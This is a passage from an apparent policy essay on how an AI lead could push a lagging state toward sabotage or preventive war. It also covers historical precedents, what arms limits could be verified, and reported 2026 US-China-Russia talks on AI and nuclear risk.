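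In later versions of Root's model, repeated play makes the competition worse, although in many games it makes cooperation easier because each side can punish cheating. Wonder weapons and the option of striking first also make the competition worse. He finds more room for cooperation when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI that nobody controls or that spreads to other groups. The basic model treats the two countries alike, but a lagging state has less to lose from mutual sabotage than the leading state, so it may be more willing to start it.

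### Striking before the window closes

A state that expects to lose its deterrent may decide to fight while it still can. Suppose its leaders rate the harm of losing power at 150 and of nuclear war at 200, and see a 40 per cent chance that the leading state will eventually remove them. If they wait, their average loss is 60. A sabotage campaign that halved the chance of removal but carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war would reduce the average loss to 47, so they would choose sabotage. A nuclear first strike would still make no sense, because it would start the war they rate at 200.

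The incentive therefore favours sabotage or a limited attack, but a limited attack could escalate. A nuclear strike could look sensible to leaders who thought war was coming anyway, or who cared little whether their citizens lived once they themselves had lost power, as some dictators seem to.

States have sometimes started wars because they expected to grow weaker relative to a rival. In 1914 German generals feared that by about 1917 Russia's army would be too strong to beat. In 1941 Japanese planners expected their navy's strength to fall from 70 per cent of the American navy's to 30 per cent by 1944, and an American embargo was cutting off their oil. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that fear of decline lies behind most major wars.

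But most declining powers cut back instead. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases of great powers in relative decline since 1870 and found that between 11 and 15 reduced their commitments. A state that expects to be disarmed has more to fear than one losing its rank, so their figures may understate the danger.

The Soviet Union is the closest precedent. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer model to score Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. According to a secret American review from 1990, Soviet officials felt safe at 60 or above, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Soviet intelligence officers abroad were also looking for signs of an American first strike. The Soviet Union did not attack, and a few years later it was negotiating arms cuts. But it could still retaliate from its submarines and silos, so its leaders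 never had to choose between using their weapons and losing them.

### What could the two sides limit?

States can verify limits on things they can count. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads and make up to 18 inspections a year. States could also count interceptors in orbit, although they might need to inspect satellites before launch to identify disguised ones. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside.

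Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. A limit on computing power would also weaken as better methods let laboratories do more with fewer chips. A ban on tracking missile submarines would be almost impossible to check, since the state with the submarines would have to know that somebody was following them. Inspections can also help an attacker, because a lagging state that lets inspectors see its mobile launchers reveals information about where it keeps them. This is one reason a state with a small arsenal may prefer secrecy.

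Leading states have sometimes accepted limits on a technology they were ahead in. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, although its missile defence technology was probably better than the Soviet Union's. It did so because both countries expected defences to provoke a larger build-up of missiles. A leading state could accept limits on orbiting interceptors for the same reason. It might also want its rival to avoid a launch-on-warning policy, since a false alarm could lead the rival to fire on its cities.

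The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when Russia was too weak to stop it. A lagging state has to worry that an AI agreement would end the same way. The leading state has little reason to accept limits if it expects to be much stronger in two years. The best time for a deal is probably before either side knows how large the lead will become.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China rely on restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House and RAND's collection that faster AI development could make relations more stable. If uncertainty is the main danger, a short race might be safer than a long one, but it would leave less time to negotiate.

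### The talks of autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. They also set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next round was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

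On 19 November Putin joined them for a summit in Shenzhen. In their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no new arms-control agreement and gave no timetable for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

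The declaration does not mention AI. The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise came with a way to check it, and a government could keep both while building the means to disarm its rival, as long as a person gave the order to use them.

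The new channels could help in an incident like the one with the Chinese ship, if officials on each side call each other before they send aircraft. None of the agreements limits interceptors, submarine tracking or AI itself. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.
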